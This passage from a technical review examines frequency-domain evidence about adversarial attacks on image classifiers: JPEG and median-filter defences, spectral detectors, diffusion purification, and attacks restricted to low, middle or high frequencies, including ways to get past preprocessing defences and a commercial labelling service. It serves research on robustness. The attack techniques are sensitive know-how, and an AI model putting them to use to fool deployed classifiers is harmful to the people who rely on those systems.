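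Their hypothesis was about JPEG images rather than high frequencies. Most image datasets consist of JPEG files, and they suspected that an attack moves an image away from the set of images that JPEG can produce, while compression moves it back. They suggested examining the DCT of adversarial images to test this, but had not done so.

*Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) made the frequency argument explicit and described JPEG as selective blurring. The researchers trained nine networks, each on images of a different JPEG quality, and combined their predictions on nine compressed copies of each test image by vote. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy from 29% to 80% under FGSM with a budget of 0.02, and from 27% to 83% under DeepFool. The DeepFool result matched the accuracy on clean images.

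One observation by Das and colleagues fits the high-frequency explanation less well. DeepFool's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell most steeply at JPEG quality 100, where the rounding changes very little. They suspected that the drop came from the loss of colour resolution, which their JPEG software caused at every quality setting. Lowering colour resolution removes high frequencies from the colour channels, so DeepFool's perturbations may have been concentrated there. But DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so its images may also have been so close to the decision boundary that almost any processing would restore the original label.

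The defence's effect on accuracy also depended on the dataset. Heavy compression reduced accuracy noticeably on CIFAR-10 but much less on traffic signs, which the researchers had scaled to 48 pixels. They attributed the difference to the small size of CIFAR-10 images.

In *Shield*, a follow-up on ImageNet, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) compressed each 8×8 tile at a randomly chosen quality. They reported that their methods eliminated up to 94% of black-box attacks, and up to 98% of attacks by someone who had the network's weights but did not know about the defence. They argued that attacks tend to add high frequencies because they are not designed to preserve the image's spectrum. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) gives a similar explanation for its finding that the newer JPEG2000 format works better than JPEG, especially at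 high compression.

Other filters work on the same principle. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it, and total-variation denoising reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels. Both can remove useful detail along with the perturbation. *Shield* tested median windows of only 3 and 5 pixels, because larger ones made the network extremely inaccurate.

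Most of these results come from attackers who did not know about the defence. In 2017, Das and colleagues proposed that a defender whose scheme became known could switch to a different mix of JPEG qualities, but this helps only while the new mix stays secret. JPEG's rounding step also hinders ordinary gradient attacks, because rounding has zero gradient almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real defence on the image but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

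In results that Pei and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, BPDA reduced accuracy from 95% to 9% for a 2018 defence that moves images towards more probable ones, and from 94% to 15% for a 2019 defence that masks parts of an image and reconstructs them. Both defences clean the image before classification, though neither uses JPEG or blurring. Attackers can also avoid the frequencies that a filter removes. Sharma and colleagues found that the top-placed defences from a 2017 competition were nearly as vulnerable as undefended models to low-frequency perturbations.

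### Detectors that use the spectrum

A spectral detector tries to identify perturbed images without removing the perturbation. In *SpectralDefense*, Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) trained a linear classifier on the DFT magnitudes of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. Its accuracy was 98% for FGSM and 94% for PGD, but only 59% for DeepFool and 55% for Carlini-Wagner, compared with 50% for guessing. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner both fooled the VGG-16 network on every image, so a perturbation can succeed without leaving a clear trace in the image's magnitude spectrum. A second detector, which used the Fourier phase of the network's internal activations, reached 86% for DeepFool and 87% for Carlini-Wagner.

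DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner both minimise the perturbation, so their spectra might have the same shape as PGD's but be too faint to detect. Lorenz, Harder and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain*, showed that size matters a great deal. They used a similar detector against AutoAttack, with one network for each dataset:

| Budget | CIFAR-10: attack success | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | ImageNet: attack success | ImageNet: attacks missed |
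|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 0.3% | 100% | 8.7% |
| 2/255 | 93% | 5% | 100% | 28% |
| 1/255 | 50% | 23% | 99.9% | 44% |

On ImageNet, an attacker could therefore use a budget of 1/255, fool the network almost every time and escape detection in 44% of cases. The paper's headline detection rates of 100% and 99.3% reflect missed attacks but not false alarms. The F1 score, which reflects both, was 87% for ImageNet at 8/255, which implies that more than a fifth of the alarms were false.

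The F1 score also varied between attacks that could change each pixel by the same amount. With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it was 94% for one of AutoAttack's PGD variants but 64% for Square, a black-box attack based on random search. The difference probably lies in the pattern of the perturbation.

Harder and colleagues also trained detectors on separate parts of the spectrum and concluded that attacks are a mid-frequency issue. For an iterated version of FGSM, detectors using frequency indices 8 to 16 and 16 to 24 worked very well, while those using 0 to 8 and 24 to 32 were only slightly better than guessing. But the DFT of an image is symmetric. As the paper's formula numbers the coefficients, indices 24 to 32 mirror 0 to 8, so both ends of the range are low frequencies and the middle is high. If the experiment used this order, the detectors worked best at high frequencies. This would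 be unsurprising, because clean images have so little energy there that even noise with a flat spectrum stands out.

A more recent detector, *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), relies less on the spectrum. It describes each image with 51 numbers, of which nine concern the spectrum and 39 the direction and strength of brightness changes. The share of energy at middle frequencies was among the most useful features. The best of three classifiers was at least 99.5% accurate on the attack it was trained on and averaged 95% across tests on other attacks. The lowest result was 86%, for a small neural network trained on Carlini-Wagner images and tested on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial images.

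*FeatureLens* also includes a proof that clean and attacked images are linearly separable, but the proof builds the separating boundary from a single clean image and its attacked version. Such a boundary exists between any two different points, so the proof does not show that attacks have anything in common. A common spectral signature would require one boundary that works for all such pairs.

High accuracy on known attacks shows only that those attacks share some recognisable trace. The trace may be a small part of the perturbation, and an attacker who knows about the detector can try to avoid leaving it. Harder and colleagues left open how well their method would work against such an attacker.

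### Purification that treats frequency bands differently

Recent defences use diffusion models, image generators that learn to turn noise into pictures. The defender adds noise to the attacked image to mask the perturbation, and the model then removes the noise step by step. This can also destroy content that the classifier needs. Pei and colleagues try to limit this loss with FreqPure. At each step, it copies the amplitudes of the lowest frequencies from the attacked image, keeps their phases close to that image's, and takes the rest from the diffusion model's output.

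Their measurements extend those of Zifan Wang and colleagues to 512 ImageNet images, several attacks and five networks, including a vision transformer. Damage again rose with frequency, so the pattern is not limited to CIFAR-10 or VGG-19. However, noise with a flat spectrum would produce the same trend.

FreqPure's details suggest that perturbations affect much more than the highest frequencies. Pei and colleagues found phase damage at all frequencies and warn that copying even the low-frequency phases exactly would preserve part of the perturbation. The best setting in their tuning experiments copied amplitudes only below 3 cycles per image, which is 25 of the 1,024 waves on a 32×32 grid, so the diffusion model replaces nearly the whole amplitude spectrum.

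FreqPure's frequency rules increased accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 72% to 77%. Most of the protection therefore came from the diffusion process itself.

*MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) plots the spectra of several attacks and reports that all of them concentrate in high frequencies, although their shapes and strengths differ considerably. These plots are more direct evidence about energy than relative change is, but their shape depends on whether they sum or average the waves at each frequency. The paper also notes that attacked images match clean ones at low and middle frequencies and diverge at high ones, but flat noise would have the same effect. It cites Yin and colleagues in support of the high-frequency view, while Harder and colleagues cite the same work against it.

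*MANI-Pure* adds a new way of injecting noise to FreqPure. It gives more weight to frequency bands in which the image has little energy, converts these weights into a map over the pixels and multiplies random noise by that map. The aim is to direct noise at vulnerable high frequencies, but this procedure does not do so. If independent noise values with variance 1 are multiplied by pixel weights Wₙ, the expected energy in every DFT coefficient is the same:

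E|F(k)|² = Σₙ Wₙ²

The map changes where in the picture the noise is strong but leaves the expected spectrum flat, so any benefit can't come from matching the noise to the perturbation's frequencies. Used alone, the new noise raised accuracy under PGD only from 85.6% to 86.3%, a gain of four of the 512 test images.

The strength of the attack matters much more. Huang and colleagues found that FreqPure kept 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with 10 steps, whereas Pei and colleagues had measured 59% under PGD with 200 steps and the same budget. The two groups used different classifiers, so the number of steps may not account for the whole gap, but a defence that seems to work almost fully in one evaluation can lose a third of its accuracy in another.

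Of the three questions about the claim, this evidence best answers the one about sensitivity. Standard-trained networks do respond to fine detail that people barely notice, at least on CIFAR-10. The evidence about where a perturbation's energy lies is suggestive but weak, because most of the measurements would give similar results for a flat spectrum. These experiments provide little evidence about whether attacks need high frequencies, because all of them except the one by Sharma and colleagues let the attacker use them.

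## Attacks confined to low frequencies

An attack can succeed without high frequencies. Guo and colleagues showed this on ImageNet in 2018 with attacks that could change only an image's lowest frequencies, and in 2019 Sharma and colleagues compared low-frequency attacks with attacks on other bands. A low-frequency attack usually needs a larger perturbation. It can need fewer queries to a black-box model and get past some defences, but it has no advantage in a white-box attack on an undefended network.

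### Keeping a perturbation in the low band

Both groups apply the DCT to the whole image. For an image of d × d pixels, Guo and colleagues choose a frequency ratio r between 0 and 1 and allow changes only in the top left block of rd × rd coefficients. On a 224-pixel image with r = 1/8, the block has 28 × 28 coefficients per colour channel, or 2,352 of 150,528 across all three channels. Counting from 0, wave k of the DCT completes k/2 cycles, so the highest permitted frequency is 13.5 cycles per image in each direction, compared with a maximum of about 112.

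In a random search, the attacker draws random values for the permitted coefficients, and the inverse DCT turns them into a smooth pattern of pixel changes. A gradient attack takes the DCT of the pixel gradient and uses only the part inside the block to update the permitted coefficients. Guo and colleagues did this with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no sign step, so the perturbation stays strictly within the band.

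Sharma and colleagues used an L∞ attack, which does take the sign of the gradient and so creates new frequencies outside the band. They dealt with this by putting the filter between the perturbation and the network:

g = ∇_δ L(h(x + FreqMask(δ); θ), y)

FreqMask sets all coefficients outside the band to zero, so it removes whatever the sign step adds there before the network sees the image.

### How well low frequencies work on ImageNet

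Guo and colleagues began with random noise, without an attack algorithm. They added noise of a fixed L2 length to 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often this changed a ResNet-50's prediction. Noise from the full pixel space changed predictions least often. Noise limited to a low-frequency band changed them most often at around r = 1/8, and less often in narrower bands.

Random noise tests average sensitivity, while the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, run at several ratios, tests what a deliberate attacker can do. The table gives the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average squared change to a pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, and the corresponding L2 length.

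| Frequency ratio r | Coefficients | Fastest wave (cycles per image) | MSE | L2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no restriction) | 150,528 | 111.5 | 0.0000278 | 2.0 | 100% |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 13.5 | 0.0000694 | 3.2 | 100% |
| 1/16 | 588 | 6.5 | 0.000161 | 4.9 | 95.5% |
| 1/32 | 147 | 3 | 0.000156 | 4.8 | 56% |

With 1/64 of the coefficients, the attack still fooled the network on every image. The MSE was about 2.5 times as large, so the perturbation's L2 norm was about 1.6 times as large. Perturbations limited to waves of at most three cycles per image still fooled the network on more than half of the images. The MSE in the last row is slightly lower than in the row above, probably because the average excludes images on which the attack failed.

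By a rough estimate, the low-frequency block holds about 40% of ResNet-50's squared sensitivity in 1.6% of the directions. The estimate treats the network as a linear classifier, for which the energy of the smallest successful perturbation is inversely proportional to the squared sensitivity in the permitted directions. If ResNet-50 were equally sensitive to all waves, restricting the attack to one 64th of them would have multiplied the MSE by 64, but it rose only by a factor of 2.5. The true share may differ because networks aren't linear and the Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't always find the shortest perturbation.

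The same estimate shows why energy and sensitivity should be considered separately. If an unrestricted L2 perturbation followed the gradient, about 60% of its energy would be above 13.5 cycles per image, because almost all of the waves are there. But each wave in the low block would have, on average, over 40 times as much energy as each wave outside it. White noise would have only 1.6% of its energy in the low block.

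### Savings for black-box attacks

A black-box attacker has to find a good direction by trial and error, and succeeds more often with low-frequency noise. Guo and colleagues modified two existing attacks on ResNet-50 to draw low-frequency noise.

The boundary attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies. At each step it adds random noise, shifts the image slightly towards the original and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. The other attack, natural evolution strategies (NES), needs the network's loss. It adds many random noise patterns to the image, measures the loss for each one and averages the patterns, weighted by their losses, to estimate the gradient.

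| Attack | Goal | Median queries, all frequencies | Median queries, low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | Any wrong label | 4,020 | 1,128 |
| NES | A chosen wrong label | 22,389 | 12,444 |

The boundary attack counted as successful once the MSE fell below 0.001. Part of its nearly fourfold reduction in queries comes from making fewer queries per step. The original version makes two, one after adding the noise and one after moving towards the original image. The low-frequency version uses a fixed, large noise step and makes only one. Counted in steps, the median falls from about 2,010 to 1,128, a factor of 1.8, which is the same as for NES.

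The two attacks also used different cutoffs for "low" frequencies. NES used r = 1/2, which removes only the higher half of the frequencies in each direction. For the boundary attack, an automatic procedure chose a ratio between 1/4 and 1/32 for each image. No single ratio was best throughout, because the perturbation shrank quickly for about 2,500 steps and then stalled with a wide band, but shrank more slowly and ended up small with a narrow one.

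Low-frequency noise also got past defences that clean the image first. The original boundary attack made no progress against JPEG compression at quality 75 or a defence that reduces colours to 3 bits. The low-frequency version brought the average MSE down to about 0.001 within 30,000 queries, without using information about which defence was in place. JPEG largely preserves low frequencies. At r = 1/8 on a 224-pixel image, the perturbation mostly changes the average brightness or colour of whole JPEG tiles. Measurements in *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) indicate that these averages keep at least about 95% of their magnitude through compression, while the highest frequencies keep only 15–20% at quality 50.

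Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. The low-frequency attack changed the top label of one photograph from "dog breed" to "close-up". Its perturbation was already fairly unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, whereas the original attack had not found a small enough one after 8,000. They demonstrated this on individual images and did not report a success rate.

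### Low frequencies or just a smaller search space?

To find out whether low-frequency attacks succeed only because they have fewer numbers to choose, Sharma and colleagues compared four masks that each keep the same number of DCT coefficients:

- The low mask keeps the n × n lowest coefficients.
- The high mask removes a block of low coefficients and keeps the ones beyond it.
- The middle mask removes equally many coefficients from the bottom and the top of the range.
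- The random mask keeps randomly chosen rows and columns of the coefficient grid, with results averaged over three draws.

The images were 299 pixels wide, and n was 256, 128, 64 or 32. At n = 128, each mask keeps 18% of the coefficients, and the low mask allows frequencies up to 63.5 cycles per image. At n = 32, the limit is 15.5. The attack was the momentum iterative method, a relative of PGD that combines the current gradient with gradients from earlier steps. It won the attack track of a competition at NeurIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference.

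Only the low mask helped. A smaller search space therefore does not explain the success of low-frequency attacks, since all four masks should then have helped. The low mask beat the other three in every setting, whether the attacker had full access to the target or used perturbations made on a different model. Removing high frequencies in other ways, by blurring the perturbation or by shrinking and then enlarging it, gave much the same results as the low mask.

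A short calculation leads to the same conclusion for the noise test of Guo and colleagues. For a linear classifier with gradient g, random noise of length ρ in a set S of k directions typically shifts the score by

ρ · ‖g_S‖ / √k

where g_S is the part of the gradient within S. Choosing half of the waves at random halves k but also halves ‖g_S‖² on average, so the typical shift stays the same. The noise becomes more effective only if S contains waves to which the network is more sensitive than average.

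Query-based attacks may also benefit from the small size of the low-frequency space, because an attacker who can make thousands of queries can explore 147 or 588 coefficients fairly thoroughly. Sharma and colleagues tested only gradient and transfer attacks, and Guo and colleagues did not run their query attacks on equally many random or high frequencies.

### The advantage appears against defended models

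The low mask was the best of the four masks against every kind of model, but it beat the unrestricted attack only against defended models. Sharma and colleagues used 1,000 images and two main targets, the undefended NasNet and an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet. They also placed the preprocessing steps of the four best defences from the NeurIPS competition in front of the second network. These were a trained denoiser, random resizing and padding, a set of geometric transformations such as rotation and zoom, and median smoothing. The budget was 16/255 for attacks aiming at any wrong label and 32/255 for attacks aiming at a chosen one.

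| Target | Low-frequency attack compared with the unrestricted attack |
|---|---|
| NasNet, full access | Worse |
| Adversarially trained network, full access, one step | Better |
| Adversarially trained network, full access, ten steps | Slightly worse |
| Adversarially trained network, full access, chosen label | Better |
| The same network behind a competition defence, perturbation made without the defence | Much better |
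| Transfer to defended networks, any wrong label | Much better |
| Transfer to defended networks, chosen label | Both fail |
| Transfer between undefended networks | No better |

The winning defence, the denoiser, added no protection against low-frequency perturbations. It had worked against ordinary attacks only because they used higher frequencies.

The low-frequency attack worked about equally well on defended and undefended models, while the unrestricted attack was much weaker against the defended ones. Sharma and colleagues conclude that these defences reduced vulnerability mainly outside the low-frequency band. They leave open whether robustness to low-frequency perturbations is inherently hard to achieve or whether adversarial training had rarely produced such perturbations for models to learn from.

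In a white-box attack, the unrestricted attacker can also choose any low-frequency perturbation, so the restriction can only help the attack find good perturbations that were already available. This explains why the low mask helped when the attack had a single step or a hard goal, and stopped helping when the unrestricted attack had ten steps to find any wrong label. In a transfer attack, the benefit can be more lasting because the best perturbation for one model may not be the best for another.

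### The CIFAR-10 test

Sharma and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, against the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The attack had ten steps and a budget of 8/255, and it kept the lowest-frequency n × n of the 32 × 32 coefficients.

| n | Share of coefficients kept | Success with full access | Success of transfer from an adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
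| 32 (no restriction) | 100% | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 | 6.25% | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% |

Perturbations made on a standard-trained network succeeded on only 14.4% of images without a frequency restriction. The rate stayed the same as the band narrowed, then fell to 14.0% at n = 4. On ImageNet, by contrast, narrowing the band had made transfer to adversarially trained networks much more successful. Sharma and colleagues think the results differ because a 32-pixel image is too small to have a rich spectrum, though the content of the dataset could also explain the difference.

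Low-frequency attacks were still fairly effective. The network misclassified 12.9% of the test images without any attack, and the success rates appear to include these errors. Subtracting them leaves 41.7 percentage points for the unrestricted attack with full access, 24.1 for the same attack with n = 8, and 13.6 with n = 4, which used waves of no more than 1.5 cycles per image.

The table also lacks the comparison with high, middle and random masks that made the ImageNet experiment convincing. Removing coefficients of any kind should weaken a white-box attack that already works well, so without those masks the results can't show whether low frequencies are less useful than other frequencies on CIFAR-10.

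### Are low-frequency perturbations visible?

An adversarial perturbation is supposed to be small, which people usually take to mean invisible. According to Maiya and colleagues, Haohan Wang and colleagues objected that low-frequency perturbations visibly change the image. If that were always true, researchers could learn little from the success of low-frequency attacks about the perturbations they care about.

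Sharma and colleagues found support for this objection in their own images. At a budget of 16/255, they could see the perturbations for n = 128 and below, although a standing woman in one picture was still recognizable. They considered unrestricted perturbations with the same budget imperceptible. They concluded that the L∞ norm is a poor measure of visibility, since two perturbations with the same maximum change can look very different.

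Maiya and colleagues reply that low-frequency perturbations are imperceptible on larger datasets. Their budget for ImageNet and TinyImageNet was 4/255, a quarter of the competition's, so a perturbation that uses the whole budget has a sixteenth of the energy of one that uses the competition's whole budget. They support the reply with example images, not a test on human observers. Their L∞ attack also leaks some energy into higher frequencies, so the examples are not purely low-frequency.

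The two observations are compatible because they concern perturbations of different sizes. The white-box perturbations of Guo and colleagues at r = 1/8 were also small, with a root-mean-square change of only about 2/255, and the researchers describe them as imperceptible. It is therefore reasonable to object that low-frequency attacks at 16/255 are visible, but this doesn't show that all successful low-frequency perturbations must be.

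High frequencies don't guarantee invisibility at 16/255 either. *Latent Transfer Attack* reports a study in which eight people judged whether images were original or modified. They judged 91.5% of the clean images to be original, but only 11.5% and 19.2% of the images from two attacks that work directly on pixels, and 19.0% of those from the paper's own low-frequency attack. The study is too small for fine distinctions, but it contradicts the assumption that people can't see ordinary perturbations at this budget.

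### Low-frequency attacks since 2025

Recent attacks often produce low-frequency perturbations with an image generator instead of a DCT mask. *Latent Transfer Attack* uses the autoencoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent code, and the decoder turns the code back into an image. The attack changes the code to raise a classifier's loss, averaged over random resizings and crops, and blurs the change every ten steps. It does not explicitly restrict high frequencies in the final image, but the decoder tends to turn small changes in the code into smooth changes in the image. The attack's power spectrum, averaged over rings of equal frequency and over 100 images, falls off much more steeply than those of the attacks it was compared with.

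The attack had an average success rate of 89.9% over nine models when its perturbations were made on a ResNet-50, which was one of the nine. The best competing attack reached 83.4%. The gap was much wider against five defences, at 70.8% to 47.9%. Low frequencies had also helped most against defended models in 2019.

The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the attack only penalizes changes that exceed its budget of 16/255, rather than ruling them out. The paper reports the size of the changes as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, where lower values mean larger changes. No perturbation within 16/255 can score below 24.0 decibels, but this attack averaged 22.3 with the ResNet-50 and 18.8 with a VGG-16. These values correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 20/255 and 29/255. The competing pixel-based attacks scored between 24.9 and 27.8, which is compatible with the limit. Varying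 the budget between 4/255 and 32/255 hardly affected the success rate, which also suggests that the penalty did little to limit the attack.

Part of the change comes from the autoencoder itself. Encoding and decoding an image with no attack changes it by about 13/255 on the same measure, but this led to errors on only 10.2% of images.

Perturbations transferred less well when they were blurred. The average success rate was 98.2% without blurring, 89.9% with the code's regular blurring, and 82.3% with stronger blurring. Blurring also makes the perturbation smaller, so the drop may come from the smaller size as well as the lost detail.

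Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, report a similar trade-off. Their attack changes a diffusion model's latent code partway through image generation. It uses a wavelet transform to separate the code's coarse structure from its fine structure, and changes only the coarse part. *IDATA* presents this restriction as a way to improve transfer, but in its own test the average success rate fell from 67.1% to 64.4%. Visual quality improved, with a measure of perceived difference from the original falling from 0.162 to 0.143. Because the restriction applies to the code and not to the pixels, it doesn't guarantee a low-frequency perturbation in the final image.

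*Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations* (2025) describes a network that alters only the coarse, low-frequency wavelet components of a photograph, so that face-swapping software produces an obviously fake result. In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack restricted to low frequencies succeeded on 79% of inputs to a vision-language model.

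Black-box attacks still rely on low frequencies to save queries. *GSBA^K* (Reza, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates gradients with noise from the same kind of low-frequency DCT block that Guo and colleagues introduced, to replace a model's several most likely labels at once. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses frequency to choose a better starting point for an attacker who sees only the predicted label. The attack splits the image into tiles, measures how much each DCT coefficient varies between tiles, and draws noise with the same variances. Photographs contain mostly low frequencies, so the noise does too. The attack then keeps only the sign of each pixel change.

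On a ResNet-50, a perturbation in this direction needed an average L2 length of 28.9 to change the label, compared with 49.4 for Gaussian noise. Liu and colleagues attribute this advantage to a match between the frequencies that vary most in clean images and those to which networks are most sensitive. They added noise to one tile frequency at a time and found that the loss generally fell as the frequency rose, in a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network as well as in the ResNet-50. However, the match was poor for the ResNet-50's response to brightness, where the correlation was only 0.03, against 0.81 for the transformer and 0.70 for the adversarially trained network.

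Lower frequencies are not always better for an attack. Two earlier attacks, RayS and ADBA, start by shifting every pixel in the same direction, which is a change at zero frequency. These starting directions needed average L2 lengths of 148 and 115 to fool the network, far more than Gaussian noise needed. A uniform change in brightness is a poor way to fool a network, and the most effective low-frequency perturbations vary slowly across the image.

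## Attacks confined to middle and high frequencies

No single frequency band is necessary for a successful attack. Guo and colleagues fooled a ResNet-50 on ImageNet using only the lowest frequencies, and a later attack fooled the same architecture while leaving those frequencies almost unchanged. It is harder to say which band makes attacks most effective for a given perturbation budget, because most studies change more than the frequency when they compare bands.

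### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

A successful low-frequency attack shows that low frequencies are sufficient, but they are special only if the same attack does worse on other bands under the same conditions. Sharma and colleagues kept one of these conditions, the number of coefficients, fixed by using masks of equal size.

The norm and the budget matter too, because two perturbations can be equal in one norm and unequal in another. Under an L∞ budget of 8/255, a checkerboard can change every pixel by the full amount, while a smooth wave reaches it only at its peaks and so has half the energy. Similarly, *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) tests four versions of an attack meant to hide photographs from face recognition. All four had a mean budget of 16/255, but the budget peaked at 32/255 in the versions concentrated on the face and at 16/255 in the evenly spread ones.

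The budget must also be small enough for some attacks to fail. If every band gives a success rate near 100%, the test can't rank the bands.

Finally, perturbations of equal norm can differ in visibility, so the most effective frequency band can depend on which of the two is held equal. Researchers should compare bands at equal norm to learn what a model is sensitive to, and at equal visibility to learn what an attacker can hide.

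### High frequencies as a way to hide

*Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin et al., 2022) kept perturbations at high frequencies to make them harder to see. It used a wavelet transform, which, unlike the DCT, also records where in the image each pattern occurs. The simplest version, the Haar wavelet, replaces each 2×2 block of pixels with one average, which goes into the low-frequency band, and three differences, which go into the high-frequency bands.

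The attack minimises

λ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₁ + L(x, x′)

where x′ is the attacked image and φ rebuilds an image from the low band alone. The loss L falls as the network's internal representation of x′ moves away from that of x and towards that of a very different image. The other term penalises low-frequency changes but doesn't forbid them.

| Dataset | Success without penalty | Success with penalty | Low-band change without penalty | Low-band change with penalty |
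|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.96% | 99.94% | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.90% | 99.80% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet | 98.56% | 98.01% | 1.05 | 0.06 |

In the most informative result, on ImageNet, the penalty removed almost all of the low-band change and weakened the attack by about half a percentage point. Comparing the low-band change with the total L2 change suggests that the low band held at most about 3% of the perturbation's energy, compared with 25% for white noise. This estimate is rough because some of the paper's L2 values exceed its perturbation budgets, so they may be squared lengths.

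The penalty was much less effective on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes. The low band's share was about 8% if the values are lengths and 29% if they are squared lengths. The perturbations may therefore have been no higher in frequency than white noise, so their success is weak evidence that high frequencies suffice on that dataset.

The attack did much less damage to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose accuracy fell from 85% to about 79%. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which has no frequency penalty, did slightly less damage, so the penalty probably wasn't the main reason the drop was small.

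Luo and colleagues support the claim that the perturbations are invisible with example images and with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of a neural network's representations of two sets of images. They did not test human observers.

### Bands chosen by human visibility

In *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, Deng and Karam (2020) set a separate limit on the perturbation at each frequency. Their perturbations are universal, meaning that the attacker adds the same pattern to every image. They applied the DCT to 8×8 tiles and limited each coefficient to twice the smallest change a person would notice, as estimated by a model of human contrast sensitivity.

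The limits are tightest at moderately low frequencies and loosest at the highest ones, where a coefficient can change by about eleven times as much. The limits are set for a viewer 60 cm from the screen. If the viewer moves closer or zooms in, the same pattern appears at a lower frequency relative to their field of view and may become visible.

The success measure is the fooling rate, the share of images for which the network's prediction changes. The ordinary universal perturbation in the table has an L∞ limit of 10/255 and no frequency limits.

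| Network | Ordinary universal perturbation | Middle band | Middle and high bands | All bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 55.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

On ResNet-50, a perturbation without the low band was nearly as effective as one with all bands, but on Inception-v3 it was clearly weaker. Deng and Karam describe the version with middle and high frequencies as nearly imperceptible, based on example images.

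The middle band alone also did much better than the low or high band alone, but the three bands differ in size and in permitted energy. Adding up the squared limits gives the most energy each band could hold:

| Band | Coefficients per tile | Share of the permitted energy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 8% |
| Middle | 44 | 34% |
| High | 10 | 58% |

The middle band had over four times as many coefficients as the low band and over four times the permitted energy, which could explain its advantage over the low band. It also had an advantage over the high band, even though the high band was allowed more energy. But the attack could change far fewer coefficients in the high band than in the middle band, so the comparison doesn't settle which frequencies the networks were more sensitive to.

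The perturbations suggest that the attack would have used low frequencies more if the limits had permitted it. When all bands were available, many low-frequency coefficients ended up exactly at their limits, while high-frequency ones more often stayed near zero. Deng and Karam infer that the best values for some low frequencies lay beyond the visibility thresholds, which represent the limits of human eyesight.

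The "low" band is also broad here. In a tile 8 pixels wide, it includes waves of up to 42 cycles per 224-pixel image, three times the limit in the main white-box test by Guo and colleagues.

### A wavelet study and the order of its bands

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) report in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* that perturbations lie mainly in the upper part of the low-frequency range. They used wavelet packets to split each image into a low-frequency half (a) and a high-frequency half (d), then split the resulting bands in half two more times. This gives eight bands of equal size with three-letter names such as aaa and daa.

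For each band, they measured the cosine similarity between the clean and the attacked image. A value of 1 means the two have the same pattern, and lower values mean a larger change relative to the image's content. They tested FGSM and PGD on four networks and three datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The similarity was consistently lowest in daa and dad. They read daa as the high half of the low part of the low half. On that reading, it would lie in the upper part of the low range.

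They seem to have read the band names in the wrong order. A band is the sum of its two halves, so its similarity should normally lie between those of the halves. They take da to consist of ada and dda, but in their results the average similarity is 0.68 for da and 0.90 and 0.85 for its supposed halves. If the first letter instead stands for the first split, da consists of daa (0.65) and dad (0.69), and the similarity of every other band also falls between those of its halves. Both daa and dad then come from the high half of the spectrum.

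They are in fact the highest frequencies of all. After each filter, the transform keeps only every second value, which reverses the order of the frequencies in a high half. The fastest possible wave, +1, −1, +1, −1, becomes +1, +1, a constant. The "low" part of d therefore contains the fastest waves. With the bands in their actual order, the average similarity falls at every step:

| Band | Position in the frequency range | Average similarity |
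|---|---|---|
| aaa | Lowest eighth | 0.9996 |
| aad | Second | 0.971 |
| add | Third | 0.939 |
| ada | Fourth | 0.899 |
| dda | Fifth | 0.851 |
| ddd | Sixth | 0.770 |
| dad | Seventh | 0.692 |
| daa | Highest eighth | 0.647 |

The data then agree with earlier measurements, in which relative change rises with frequency. If the perturbation is unrelated to the image's content, a similarity of 0.647 means that the perturbation has about 1.4 times as much energy as the image in that band, while 0.9996 means that it has less than a thousandth as much. White noise would show the same trend, as it would in the earlier measurements, so the study is not good evidence that perturbations concentrate in any band.

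This also explains why the pattern looks the same on all three datasets. Maiya and colleagues attacked separate frequencies and found clear differences between datasets. A measure that divides by the image's own content can hide such differences, because all three datasets consist of photographs whose energy falls with frequency.

Zhang and colleagues also built a black-box attack that changes random coefficients in chosen bands and keeps the changes that lower the network's confidence. Its results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 are more useful here because the bands are all the same size.

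| Bands used | Success rate | Average queries | Average L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| aaa | 95.5% | 182 | 1.79 |
| daa | 63.7% | 263 | 2.20 |
| dad | 82.2% | 219 | 1.94 |
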